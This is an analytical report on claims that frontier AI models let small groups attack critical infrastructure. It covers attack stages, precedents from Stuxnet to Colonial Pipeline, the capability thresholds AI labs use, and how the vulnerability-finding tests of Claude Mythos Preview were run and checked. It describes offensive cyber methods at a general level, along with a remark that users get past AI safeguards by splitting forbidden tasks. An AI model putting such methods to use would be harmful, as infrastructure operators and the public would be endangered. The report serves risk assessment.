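# Claims that frontier AI lets small groups launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and how to assess them

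## Attacks on infrastructure before AI, and the claim now made

Critical infrastructure means the systems that deliver essential services such as electricity, water, health care, transport and communications. Computers control or support nearly all of these systems, and since at least 2010 attackers have used those computers to stop services or damage machinery. Most of the attackers who reached the machinery worked for states. AI developers, governments and security specialists now say that the strongest AI models, known as frontier models, could let a handful of people without a state's staff, money or intelligence service attack power, water, hospitals or communications on a scale that once required a state. Judging this claim requires knowing what such an attack involves and what earlier attacks demanded of the people behind them.

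### The basic terms

Suppose a water company's staff log in from home through a program that reserves memory for a 20-character user name but never checks the name's length. That omission is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use. A much longer name will overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved space, which usually just crashes the program. An *exploit* is an input, or a small program that sends one, designed so that the company's computer runs the extra characters as the attacker's instructions. Turning a crash into control takes skill. According to BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, this step and scouting the target take up most of an attacker's resources.

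A software flaw is a *zero-day* while the program's maintainers are unaware of it and no fix exists. Once they have published the flaw and issued a fix, it becomes an *N-day*, which attackers can still exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. N-days do a lot of harm because many organisations install fixes late or never.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines *operational technology* (OT) as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. At a power company, OT includes the screen on which a dispatcher opens a circuit breaker at a distant substation, but not the computer that prints the electricity bills, which is part of office IT. Much of the literature refers to industrial control systems, which are the largest part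 of OT.

### The stages of an attack

In 2011, analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published a model of the steps intruders take through an office network. Assante and Lee (2015) adapted it to industrial sites in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, mainly by splitting the attack into two stages. The first is a break-in that looks much like espionage. The second is an attack on the physical process, which the intruder has to design and test separately, often after a long gap.

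The attacker begins by studying public material about the target, then gets in, perhaps with an exploit, a malicious email attachment, or a stolen password for the virtual private network (VPN) that staff use to connect remotely. Assante and Lee point out that neither exploits nor malware are essential, because an intruder with a valid password can use the tools already on the machines.

Next the attacker moves through office IT, collecting more passwords, mapping the network, and setting up channels to send commands in and carry data out. Attackers often set up several channels in case the defenders find one. Office computers tend to hold a lot of information about the plant, which the attacker can use in later stages. A supplier's network may be just as useful.

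How hard it is to cross into OT depends heavily on how the owner built the site. A well-designed site has several layers of systems and sensors between the office network and the controllers. Some owners connect their controllers directly to the internet, which lets an attacker skip the earlier stages.

An attacker who gains access to a controller does not thereby know how changing its settings will affect the physical process. For that, Assante and Lee argue, they have to understand the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the safety system that could stop the attack. They then have to build the attack for that particular installation and test it on similar equipment, which they may have to buy. Disabling a control system is much easier than making the process misbehave in a planned way or keeping the ability to strike again. Reliable physical destruction requires manipulating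 the process itself.

Operators can send engineers out to work equipment by hand, and they can reinstall the software on wiped computers. An attacker who wants to cause more than a brief interruption must therefore also hamper the recovery, or feed false readings to the control room so that nobody starts it.

### The precedents

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. Most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Maschmeyer's article *The Subversive Trilemma*, in *International Security*, puts its development time at five years, based on an analysis by the security company Symantec.

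The attack on the Ukrainian grid on 23 December 2015 has a much fuller public record, and it went through every stage. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, traces the attack back to emails sent to office staff at regional distribution companies. The attached Word and Excel files prompted readers to enable macros, small programs that such documents can carry, and anyone who agreed installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. SANS and E-ISAC found no exploit code in the incident. The intruders appear to have had access for more than six months before the outage. They collected passwords, logged in as employees, and reached the control network through VPN connections that seem to have required no second proof of identity.

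The three companies that lost power each ran a different system for managing their networks, so the intruders had to learn all three. They also wrote malicious firmware, the built-in software of a device, for the converters that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment. SANS and E-ISAC judged with high confidence that the intruders had tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. Both organisations considered the group's greatest strength to be its ability to carry out long reconnaissance and a synchronised attack on several sites, more than its tools.

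On the day, the intruders took over the operators' workstations and used them to open the breakers, striking all three companies within half an hour. Phil Tonkin, a former grid engineer who wrote *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* for the industrial security firm Dragos, recalls that operators watched their cursors move by themselves as they fought to regain control. At least 27 substations went down (one company reported 30), and about 225,000 customers lost power. To slow the repair, the intruders wiped computers, loaded the bad firmware into the converters, set backup power supplies to cut out and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls.

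Engineers went to the substations and restored power in six hours by operating them by hand, according to CyOTE (2025), a US government programme that studies attacks on OT. More than two months later, the companies were still operating the substations manually. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's consumers. The number of attackers is unclear. A US government team reported in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that "multiple external humans" had operated the breakers, but the team relied on interviews with the victims' staff and could not examine the technical evidence itself. The US government attributed the campaign to Russian state actors in a 2021 update.

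In December 2016 Ukraine lost power to a cyberattack again, this time from purpose-built malware called CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer. In the 2015 attack people had opened the breakers by hand, but this program could issue commands in the grid equipment's own protocols. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) describes it as the first malware aimed at an electric grid, and its direct effects as unimpressive compared with what its design made possible. Part of Kyiv lost power for a little over an hour. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a case collection hosted by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, estimates the loss at about a fifth of the city's consumption. Joe Slowik, a researcher whose reassessment SecurityWeek reported, believes the attackers hoped to do much greater damage. His argument, in a paper published by Dragos, rests on their failed attempt to disable protective relays,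 devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong on the line. If he is right, the blackout was only preparation for an attack on the grid's protection.

Maschmeyer counts 19 months of preparation for the 2015 attack and 31 for the 2016 attack, measuring from the start of development to the end of the operation. Counting back from each December puts both starts at about May 2014, so the longer period includes all of the shorter one. Adding the two figures would therefore count the same months twice, and they are not independent measurements. The attackers had an extra year and far more specialised malware for the 2016 attack, but it caused a shorter outage.

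The Triton malware was discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the safety controllers, the separate computers that shut a process down before it becomes dangerous. That makes it the most alarming of these cases, even though it caused no known injuries. The US government later linked it to a Russian state research institute. BlueDot gives a figure of two years, in one place for how long the attack took and in another for how long the malware lay dormant, so the figure is only rough.

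NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, spread from computer to computer and destroyed data, which required no knowledge of any physical process. It is the standard example of the harm an N-day can do, because it spread through Windows machines whose owners had not installed the available fixes. Maschmeyer says it took six months to prepare, and told the journalist Julia Angwin that it reached 65 countries. BlueDot says the shipping company Maersk came to a halt for a week. The usual estimate of the total damage is about $10 billion, which John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI cites in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*. He calls NotPetya potentially the costliest cyberattack in history and adds that other very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions.

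The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) gives firmer support for a smaller part of that total, nearly $1 billion lost by three victims. One of them was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, which lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week and its administrative computers for almost a month. The six defendants were officers in one unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Prosecutors linked the same conspiracy to both Ukrainian grid attacks and accused four of the six of writing parts of NotPetya. No court has tested these allegations, and the indictment also refers to co-conspirators, so more than four people may have worked on NotPetya.

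The attack on Colonial Pipeline, a main carrier of fuel to the US East Coast, is the only case here carried out by ordinary criminals. In May 2021, a gang called DarkSide infected the company's office network with ransomware, malware that locks data until the victim pays. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and kept it shut for several days, while filling stations ran out of fuel. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million, according to BlueDot.

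| Attack | Attacker | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (found 2010) | United States and Israel, by most accounts | Five years | Centrifuges damaged at one plant |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Russian state, according to the US government | 19 months, more than six of them inside the networks | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | GRU officers, according to US prosecutors | 31 months, overlapping with the 2015 attack | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for 75 minutes |
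| Triton (found 2017) | Russian state institute, according to the US government | Roughly two years | Safety controllers compromised at one plant |
| NotPetya, 2017 | GRU officers, according to US prosecutors | Six months | Data destroyed in 65 countries; about $10 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminal gang | None known against OT | Fuel pipeline shut for several days; $4.4 million ransom |

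### Who managed it, and how long they needed

The attacks meant to disrupt a physical process (Stuxnet, the two Ukrainian blackouts and Triton) took between a year and a half and five years, and the attackers worked for states, as far as anyone has established. In the best-documented case, the 2015 Ukrainian blackout, rare software flaws explain little of that time. Tonkin writes that the attackers needed time, access and an understanding of how power systems operate, but no zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

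Maschmeyer's more general explanation is that when attackers work inside other people's systems, gaining speed, intensity of effect or control over the result tends to reduce the others. Attackers who hurry, for example, have less time for reconnaissance, so the effects are weaker or harder to contain. He tested the idea on Russia's operations in Ukraine because conditions there favoured the attacker. The hackers were among the most skilled in the world, Ukrainian plants used a lot of Russian technology, and Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions. He still judged the strategic gain from both grid attacks to be negligible.

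Long preparation is common, but there are exceptions. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, an assessment of the first two years after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, describes two. An operation in March 2022 took a month to prepare and cut off more than 80 percent of a large Ukrainian internet provider's customers for close to 24 hours. A sabotage of the power grid in September 2022 took two months, the security company Mandiant estimates, and used only functions already present in the victim's systems. The version in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, attributes part of the speed to insider access, which some of the quick operations had gained through the conquest of territory. A small group elsewhere would seldom have such access, but the cases show that 19 months is not a minimum.

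The precedents are also a poor guide to how many people an attack needs. Accounts of them name the services and units involved but give almost no head counts. The months in the table are elapsed time, which may include a lot of waiting. Even where a state took two years with a large staff, a smaller team might also have succeeded.

The gang that attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 interrupted a major service without any help from AI and, as far as anyone knows, without touching the equipment that moves the fuel. The attack disrupted the office network, and the company would not run the pipeline in that condition. Because small groups could already do this in 2021, when a few criminals use an AI model to stop a hospital or a fuel supply, the size of the group is no evidence that the model made the attack possible.

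### The claim of 2026

People were arguing that AI would change this before any model had shown the ability. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the models causing concern, BlueDot argued that attacks on infrastructure had been rare because they were hard to carry out, and that AI would reduce the expertise and the years of preparation they required. It conceded that the models of the time could not run a whole operation alone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, gave the claim its present force. Anthropic said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the new model had found thousands of zero-days in widely used software. It withheld the model from general release and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation,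 and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It said it was worried that such abilities would soon spread to people not committed to using them safely, with possibly severe results for economies, public safety and national security, and it listed power grids and medical records among the things that depend on vulnerable software. Governments and industry bodies also issued warnings during the year.

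## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"AI enables small groups to attack infrastructure" could mean that three people with a chatbot can lock one clinic's computers, or that they can cut off a region's electricity for a week. Proving the first would provide very little evidence for the second.

Companies that build frontier models also need to state claims about cyberattacks in a testable form when they assess those models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that they write a threat model, which describes how an attacker could use AI to cause harm. It advises them to begin with the most severe outcomes, drawing on precedents such as NotPetya, and then write scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws and techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage. It also advises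 them to list the tools, skills and resources the attacker needs and to look for the steps where attackers usually get stuck, since help from AI would matter most there.

### What the claim leaves open

The word "small" describes only the number of people. Three former intelligence officers and three beginners are both small groups, but AI would save the officers labour and give the beginners knowledge. A group's funding also matters, because running a strong model for weeks can be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum observes that most companies' thresholds focus on unskilled attackers and generally leave out skilled, well-funded ones, who may be able to do the most harm. It also leaves open whether the greater danger is one group mounting a very large attack or many beginners mounting ordinary attacks that together could overwhelm defenders.

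The claim also has to define the target carefully, because a pump controller that its owner has connected to the internet without a password is far easier to attack than a closely monitored grid control centre. Companies often describe targets as "hardened", but the Forum finds limited agreement on which security practices count as the best. The number of targets matters too, since an attack reaches infrastructure scale when it cuts off an essential service across a region or at many sites at once. Even then the harm may be modest, as in the 2015 attack in Ukraine, after which power was back within six hours. A testable claim therefore has to state how long the disruption lasts and either how many people it affects or how much it costs.

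*Uplift* is the difference that access to an AI model makes to what people can do, compared with the best they could do without it. Its size depends on what "without it" includes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, makes it one condition for tracking a risk closely that the harm be "net new", meaning that the attackers in question could not cause it at the same scale and cost using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. That baseline is useful for measuring what AI as a whole has changed. When deciding whether to release one more model, it is better to compare that model with all the others attackers can already use.

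Attackers also have to get hold of the model. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to learn the most it can do, and test it again afterwards. A score from the earlier test applies to an attacker who has removed the safeguards or never faced them. That is realistic for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It is less realistic for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built to find and exploit flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released it only to vetted customers. Safeguards can also fail on a model that stays on its developer's computers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users may get past automated filters by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts.

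### Seven links

The full claim is that AI lets small groups attack infrastructure at scale when they otherwise couldn't. It consists of seven linked claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Link | Result that would establish it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | The model finds unknown flaws in software that infrastructure operators run, and the maintainers confirm them | Maintainers reject most of its reports, or it finds only flaws that are already public |
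| Exploiting it | The model's exploit takes control of an up-to-date system with the usual protections on | The exploit only crashes the system, or works only with protections off |
| Completing an intrusion | The model gets from outside a realistic network to its goal while defenders try to stop it | It stalls partway, or defenders notice and remove it |
| Affecting a physical process | Real equipment, or a faithful copy, behaves as the attacker planned despite safety systems and operators | The attacker reaches the controllers but cannot produce the planned effect, or operators quickly undo it |
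| Many sites | One operation disrupts many separately run sites, with different equipment, at about the same time | Each site takes weeks of new work, or a warning from the first victim protects the others |
| Few people | A team of a stated size, skill and budget does all of this | Such teams fail, or succeed only with outside specialists |
| Not without AI | Similar teams without the model fail, or need far more time or money | Similar teams do about as well with existing tools |

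Attackers can sometimes skip a step in an attack. The 2015 intruders in Ukraine used stolen passwords instead of exploits, and the Colonial Pipeline gang apparently never accessed a controller. A model that is poor at finding flaws might still help an attacker write deceptive emails or understand a plant's engineering drawings. A model's weakness at one step therefore refutes the claim only if attackers have no way around that step.

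A model's failure on a test is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Results depend on the model's *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps, and someone may soon build a better one. For this reason OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A failure is much stronger evidence when the testers tried hard and had at least the budget an attacker would have.

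Caution can also make a model seem more dangerous than the evidence shows. OpenAI writes in the same document that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. When a company announces that it is treating a model as dangerous, its testers may only have been unable to rule out the danger.

### From one link to the next

Success at one step of an attack is weak evidence of success at the next, because the next step usually requires something that the test left out. A model can search for flaws in a local copy of a program without facing the protections that an exploit would have to defeat. Even a reliable exploit gives an intruder access to only one machine, and the intruder must then move through an unfamiliar network without being noticed.

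Many tests of these abilities are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model's training data may include published solutions. The exercises also give the model an explicit goal, which a real attacker would often have to work out. A *cyber range*, a practice network for testing how far an attacker can get, is more realistic, but many ranges have no defenders.

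There is a wider gap between breaking into a network and controlling a physical process, since the attacker then has to understand the plant as well as its computers. The Forum lists five abilities as strong signs that a model may have crossed a dangerous threshold:

- planning an attack
- finding a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a system
- attacking a hardened target without help

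A model could do all five without ever having changed the pressure in a water main.

Repeating an attack is also hard because each site may run different systems, which the attacker has to learn separately, as in Ukraine in 2015. NotPetya reached many more victims, but it destroyed data rather than controlling machinery. Neither case shows that an attacker who can manipulate one plant can do the same at fifty.

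A model that usually succeeds at each step of an attack can still fail often at the whole attack. Suppose a model must find a flaw, exploit it, complete the intrusion and affect the process, and has an 80 percent chance of success at each step it reaches. It would complete all four steps about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A second, independent attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to about 65 percent, but defenders who noticed the first attempt would lower that chance. A test score therefore means little unless the testers also report how many attempts they allowed and whether a failure would have raised an alarm.

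The last two links, that few people are needed and that nothing else could replace the AI, concern people as much as models. When a model breaks into a practice network "alone", specialists may still have spent weeks building its scaffold and checking its work. A small group would have to do that work itself or get it from someone else. Only a comparison can show that AI made the difference. Controlled trials compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, a search engine. Most other tests measure the model by itself.

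### What the published thresholds cover

A *capability threshold* is a predefined level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Companies word their thresholds differently, and no company's threshold tests the whole claim.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

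The "or" in both definitions means that a model can reach either level by finding and exploiting flaws, without completing an intrusion. OpenAI mentions industrial systems and "unilateral actors" when it explains why Critical would be dangerous, but neither is part of the test. Its High threshold for biological weapons is more exact. It refers to help for novices, whom OpenAI defines, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The cyber thresholds don't specify a type of attacker or a baseline.

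These definitions date from April 2025. OpenAI repeated the Critical one on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it promised to change the framework but gave no new wording for the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. When OpenAI decided in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, *Path to Astra* paraphrased the old definition in slightly looser terms, changing the requirement of no human intervention to no person "guiding each step". The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, also explains GPT-6 Cyber's Critical rating in the old terms.

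The Frontier Model Forum collected other companies' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Google DeepMind's first cyber level requires a model to provide enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale". This defines the threshold by harm, but does not specify who the attacker is or how much harm counts. Anthropic's wording covered significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples included new chains of zero-day exploits and hard-to-detect intrusions. Anthropic rewrote its policy the following month, so this wording is no longer current.

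Microsoft's High level comes closest to the public claim because it names critical infrastructure and attackers of low to medium skill. Amazon defines the attacker's skill and the baseline most precisely. It specifies an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work, and the model must add something beyond publicly available research and tools.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The framework describes cyber offence as enabling large, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, for example by making them much easier to start or much more damaging. Its harm threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Both the description and the threshold are OpenAI's restatements,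 so a legal argument should rely on the Code and the statute themselves.

The same document has three tiers for cyber offence. Tier 2 largely repeats the High definition, but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". None of the other thresholds mentions the size of the attacking organisation, and OpenAI does not specify how small the organisation has to be.

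| Threshold | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Finding and exploiting flaws, or completing an intrusion | Physical effects, group size, damage |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting flaws in many critical systems, or a new kind of attack on hardened targets | Physical effects, damage, cost to the attacker |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | The same abilities as High, with uplift to small organisations | Physical effects, number of people, damage |
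| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Uplift and severe harm | Attacker, target, amount of harm |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Finding and exploiting flaws, intrusions, destructive attacks | Group size, number of sites, amount of damage |
| Microsoft, High | Uplift to less skilled attackers, including against infrastructure | Number of people and sites, amount of damage |
| EU Code and SB 53, as OpenAI restates them | Easier or more damaging attacks; deaths and losses | Group size, number of sites, harm spread over many incidents |

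The harm thresholds are far apart. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage, which is ten times the $1 billion threshold but well below OpenAI's. The 2015 Ukrainian blackout cut off an essential service across a large area, but it probably falls below both thresholds. Limiting the count to a single incident also matters, because a hundred attacks costing $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold.

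### A worked example

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and other companies published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. The signatories predict that, within months, "AI-enabled cyber attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated" because models are improving worldwide. They say hospitals and water treatment plants are among the services at risk.

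The letter doesn't mention small groups, so people who cite it as support for the small-group claim are adding something to it. Axios summarised it as a warning that AI makes sophisticated abilities cheaper and more accessible to attackers, but in the text on OpenAI's website, "cheaper" describes the work of defenders.

The prediction also needs a date, a count and a meaning for "AI-enabled". One way to supply them is this:

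> Between September 2026 and February 2027, investigators will confirm at least twice as many intrusions at hospitals and water utilities in which an AI model wrote the exploit or directed the break-in as in the previous six months. The share of these intrusions in which the intruders reach their goal despite up-to-date defences will also rise.

The investigators would have to examine the same organisations in the same way in both periods, because looking harder for signs of AI would raise the count by itself. Even a clear doubling would be silent on how many people carried out each attack. Testing the small-group claim takes a different sentence:

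> By the end of February 2027, a group of at most five people with no state support, no experience of industrial equipment and less than $100,000 will use an AI model to stop water treatment at ten or more separately run plants for at least 24 hours. Similar groups with only the tools of 2021 could not have done it.

The numbers are illustrative, but both sides should agree on numbers before they see the evidence. If February passes without such an attack, the forecast has failed, though such a group might still be able to carry one out but lack a motive or fear arrest. Changing "will" to "can" turns the forecast into a claim about ability. Researchers could test that claim on replica plants with working safety systems and live defenders, giving some teams the model and others only the older tools.

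## Measuring whether a model finds unknown vulnerabilities

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. This claim concerned the first of the seven links, finding a flaw. Researchers measure this ability by asking a model to rediscover flaws that are already public, by hiding new flaws in a program and counting how many the model finds, or by letting it search current software for flaws nobody has reported.

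### Known, planted and unknown flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether models can rediscover 1,507 publicly known flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives a project's code and a written description of one flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of model and scaffold succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2025. Because the testers know the answers, they can score attempts automatically and compare models on identical tasks.

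The description makes the task much easier than an attacker's, since it tells the model what to look for. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the whole sequence, from discovering a flaw to writing the fix, with 920 flaws from 139 projects. These flaws are also real, and a model may have read about some of them during training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of its tests, reports that this happened when Mythos Preview was asked to exploit known Linux flaws. In a few cases, the model referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. It also scored so high on most of Anthropic's existing tests that they could no longer measure its progress.

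If testers plant new flaws in code, a model can't find them by recalling its training data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated systems that find and repair them. Testers also know how many flaws they planted, so they can calculate what share a system missed. But a planted flaw may be unrealistic, either because it stands out from the code around it or because it is simpler than one that has survived twenty years of expert review.

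Searching current software for zero-days is the closest of the three to what an attacker does. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. But there is no list of right answers, so testers can count what the model found but not what it missed, and someone has to verify each report. Testers also can't easily compare searches of different programs, because a neglected program may have many more flaws left to find than a well-audited one.

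Models were finding zero-days before Mythos Preview. *CyberGym* describes 34 that turned up in 2025 during runs of its benchmark. In February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious zero-days in open-source software. The April 2026 claim about Mythos Preview was therefore about the number, seriousness and price of its finds.

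### Establishing that a finding is real

The water company's login program in the earlier example has a memory error because it writes data outside the space reserved for it. Testers can confirm such errors almost mechanically by building the program with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't and reports where this happened. If the model's input triggers the tool, the error exists. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found to the makers of Firefox, who confirmed every one.

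The tool does not show how much the error matters. The faulty code may be unreachable in a normal installation, or an attacker may only be able to crash the program.

Logic errors are harder to confirm than memory errors. Suppose a login page lets people in without a password if they visit two pages in an unusual order. The program doesn't crash, because every instruction does what the programmer wrote, so only someone who knows what the page is supposed to do can tell that it has failed. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many logic errors, including several that let strangers make themselves administrators, but acknowledge that they can't check these nearly as reliably as memory errors. Partly for this reason, they concentrated on memory errors, so their published success rates apply best to those.

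### How Anthropic searched

Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other systems. They started Mythos Preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model work on software, with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where the program might fail, ran it to test those guesses, and added debugging tools when needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it.

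Many copies of a model working on the same program tend to find the same bug, so the researchers gave each copy a different file to concentrate on. Beforehand, they had the model rate the files from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that handles data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. The search started with the highest-rated files and worked down.

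At the end, another copy of Mythos Preview judged whether each reported bug was real and interesting. This removed bugs that were technically valid but would affect almost nobody. The filter is easy to run, but it isn't independent, because a copy of the same model may repeat the mistake that produced the report.

This scaffold is simple enough that anyone with access to the model could set up something similar without a large engineering team, which matters for the claim about small groups. Sorting the results took Anthropic far more labour, but an attacker could skip much of that work because they would not need to rate every bug or write to maintainers.

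### Results and costs

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds programs many random inputs to make them crash. A model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts data. The researchers grade the worst crash it causes on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to full control over which instructions the program runs at tier 5.

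| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

At the lower tiers, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes as its predecessors. The more important difference is at tier 5, where it hijacked ten separate, fully patched programs in 7,000 attempts, or one per 700 attempts. That rate would be poor for an attacker who needs a way into one particular program, but good for an attacker who would accept any program that many organisations use.

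The best-known result is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that often runs on firewalls and routers. Its code for tracking which pieces of a data stream have arrived contained a mistake that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anyone who sent the right data could crash any machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. It was the most serious flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, and Carlini and colleagues do not describe a way to use it to take over a machine.

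The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so a fair price for the flaw includes the runs that found nothing. It should also account for the several dozen other findings from the same search. If there were 40 of them, the average cost per finding was at most about $500.

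Searching FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, cost roughly $10,000 over several hundred runs and turned up several flaws, including one that had been in the code for 16 years. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The researchers do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

Neither figure appears to cover the wages of the people who set up the searches and checked the results. Even so, a small group could afford searches at these prices. The team with $100,000 in the earlier example could pay for at least five searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one, but it couldn't have bought access to the model in April 2026.

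### The claim of "thousands"

By April, outsiders could inspect very few of the flaws behind the claim of "thousands", because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent of them. Carlini and colleagues supported the number with a sample of 198 of the model's reports, which security contractors had reviewed manually. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent, on a four-level scale from low to critical. The researchers concluded that if the rest of the findings were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

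The 198 reports were not a random sample. Anthropic sorted the findings itself and sent the most severe ones to the reviewers first. Those are likely to be the clearest cases, so agreement may be lower among the less severe ones. If the reviewers saw the model's rating before giving their own, that could also have raised agreement. A random sample of 198 would have been large enough for this purpose, with a margin of error on the 89 percent of between 4 and 5 percentage points.

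Anthropic published a much better test on 22 May. By then, outside security firms (and, in a few cases, Anthropic itself) had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had reported in open-source software and rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws, but only 62.4 percent (1,094) to be high or critical. The reports reviewed in April were presumably almost all rated high or critical too. If so, the 89 percent agreement implied that reviewers would confirm about nine in ten findings as high or critical, but they confirmed only about six in ten.

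The claim of "thousands" still held after the correction, since 62.4 percent of the 6,202 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical is almost 3,900. But this was still a projection from the reviewers' sample, which was not random. In the same update, Anthropic said that about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, most of which outsiders cannot check.

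Maintainers were stricter than the reviewers. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared maintainers' severity ratings with the model's (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the findings that both had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity suspects that the model was rating flaws generically, without instructions from someone who understood severity. Maintainers know best how people use their software, though some may prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. The comparison covers only the small share of findings that maintainers had rated by then.

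### From candidates to patches

Anthropic (2026) tracks its findings in open-source software on a public dashboard. The figures for 2 November include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines the terms.

| Stage | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any review |
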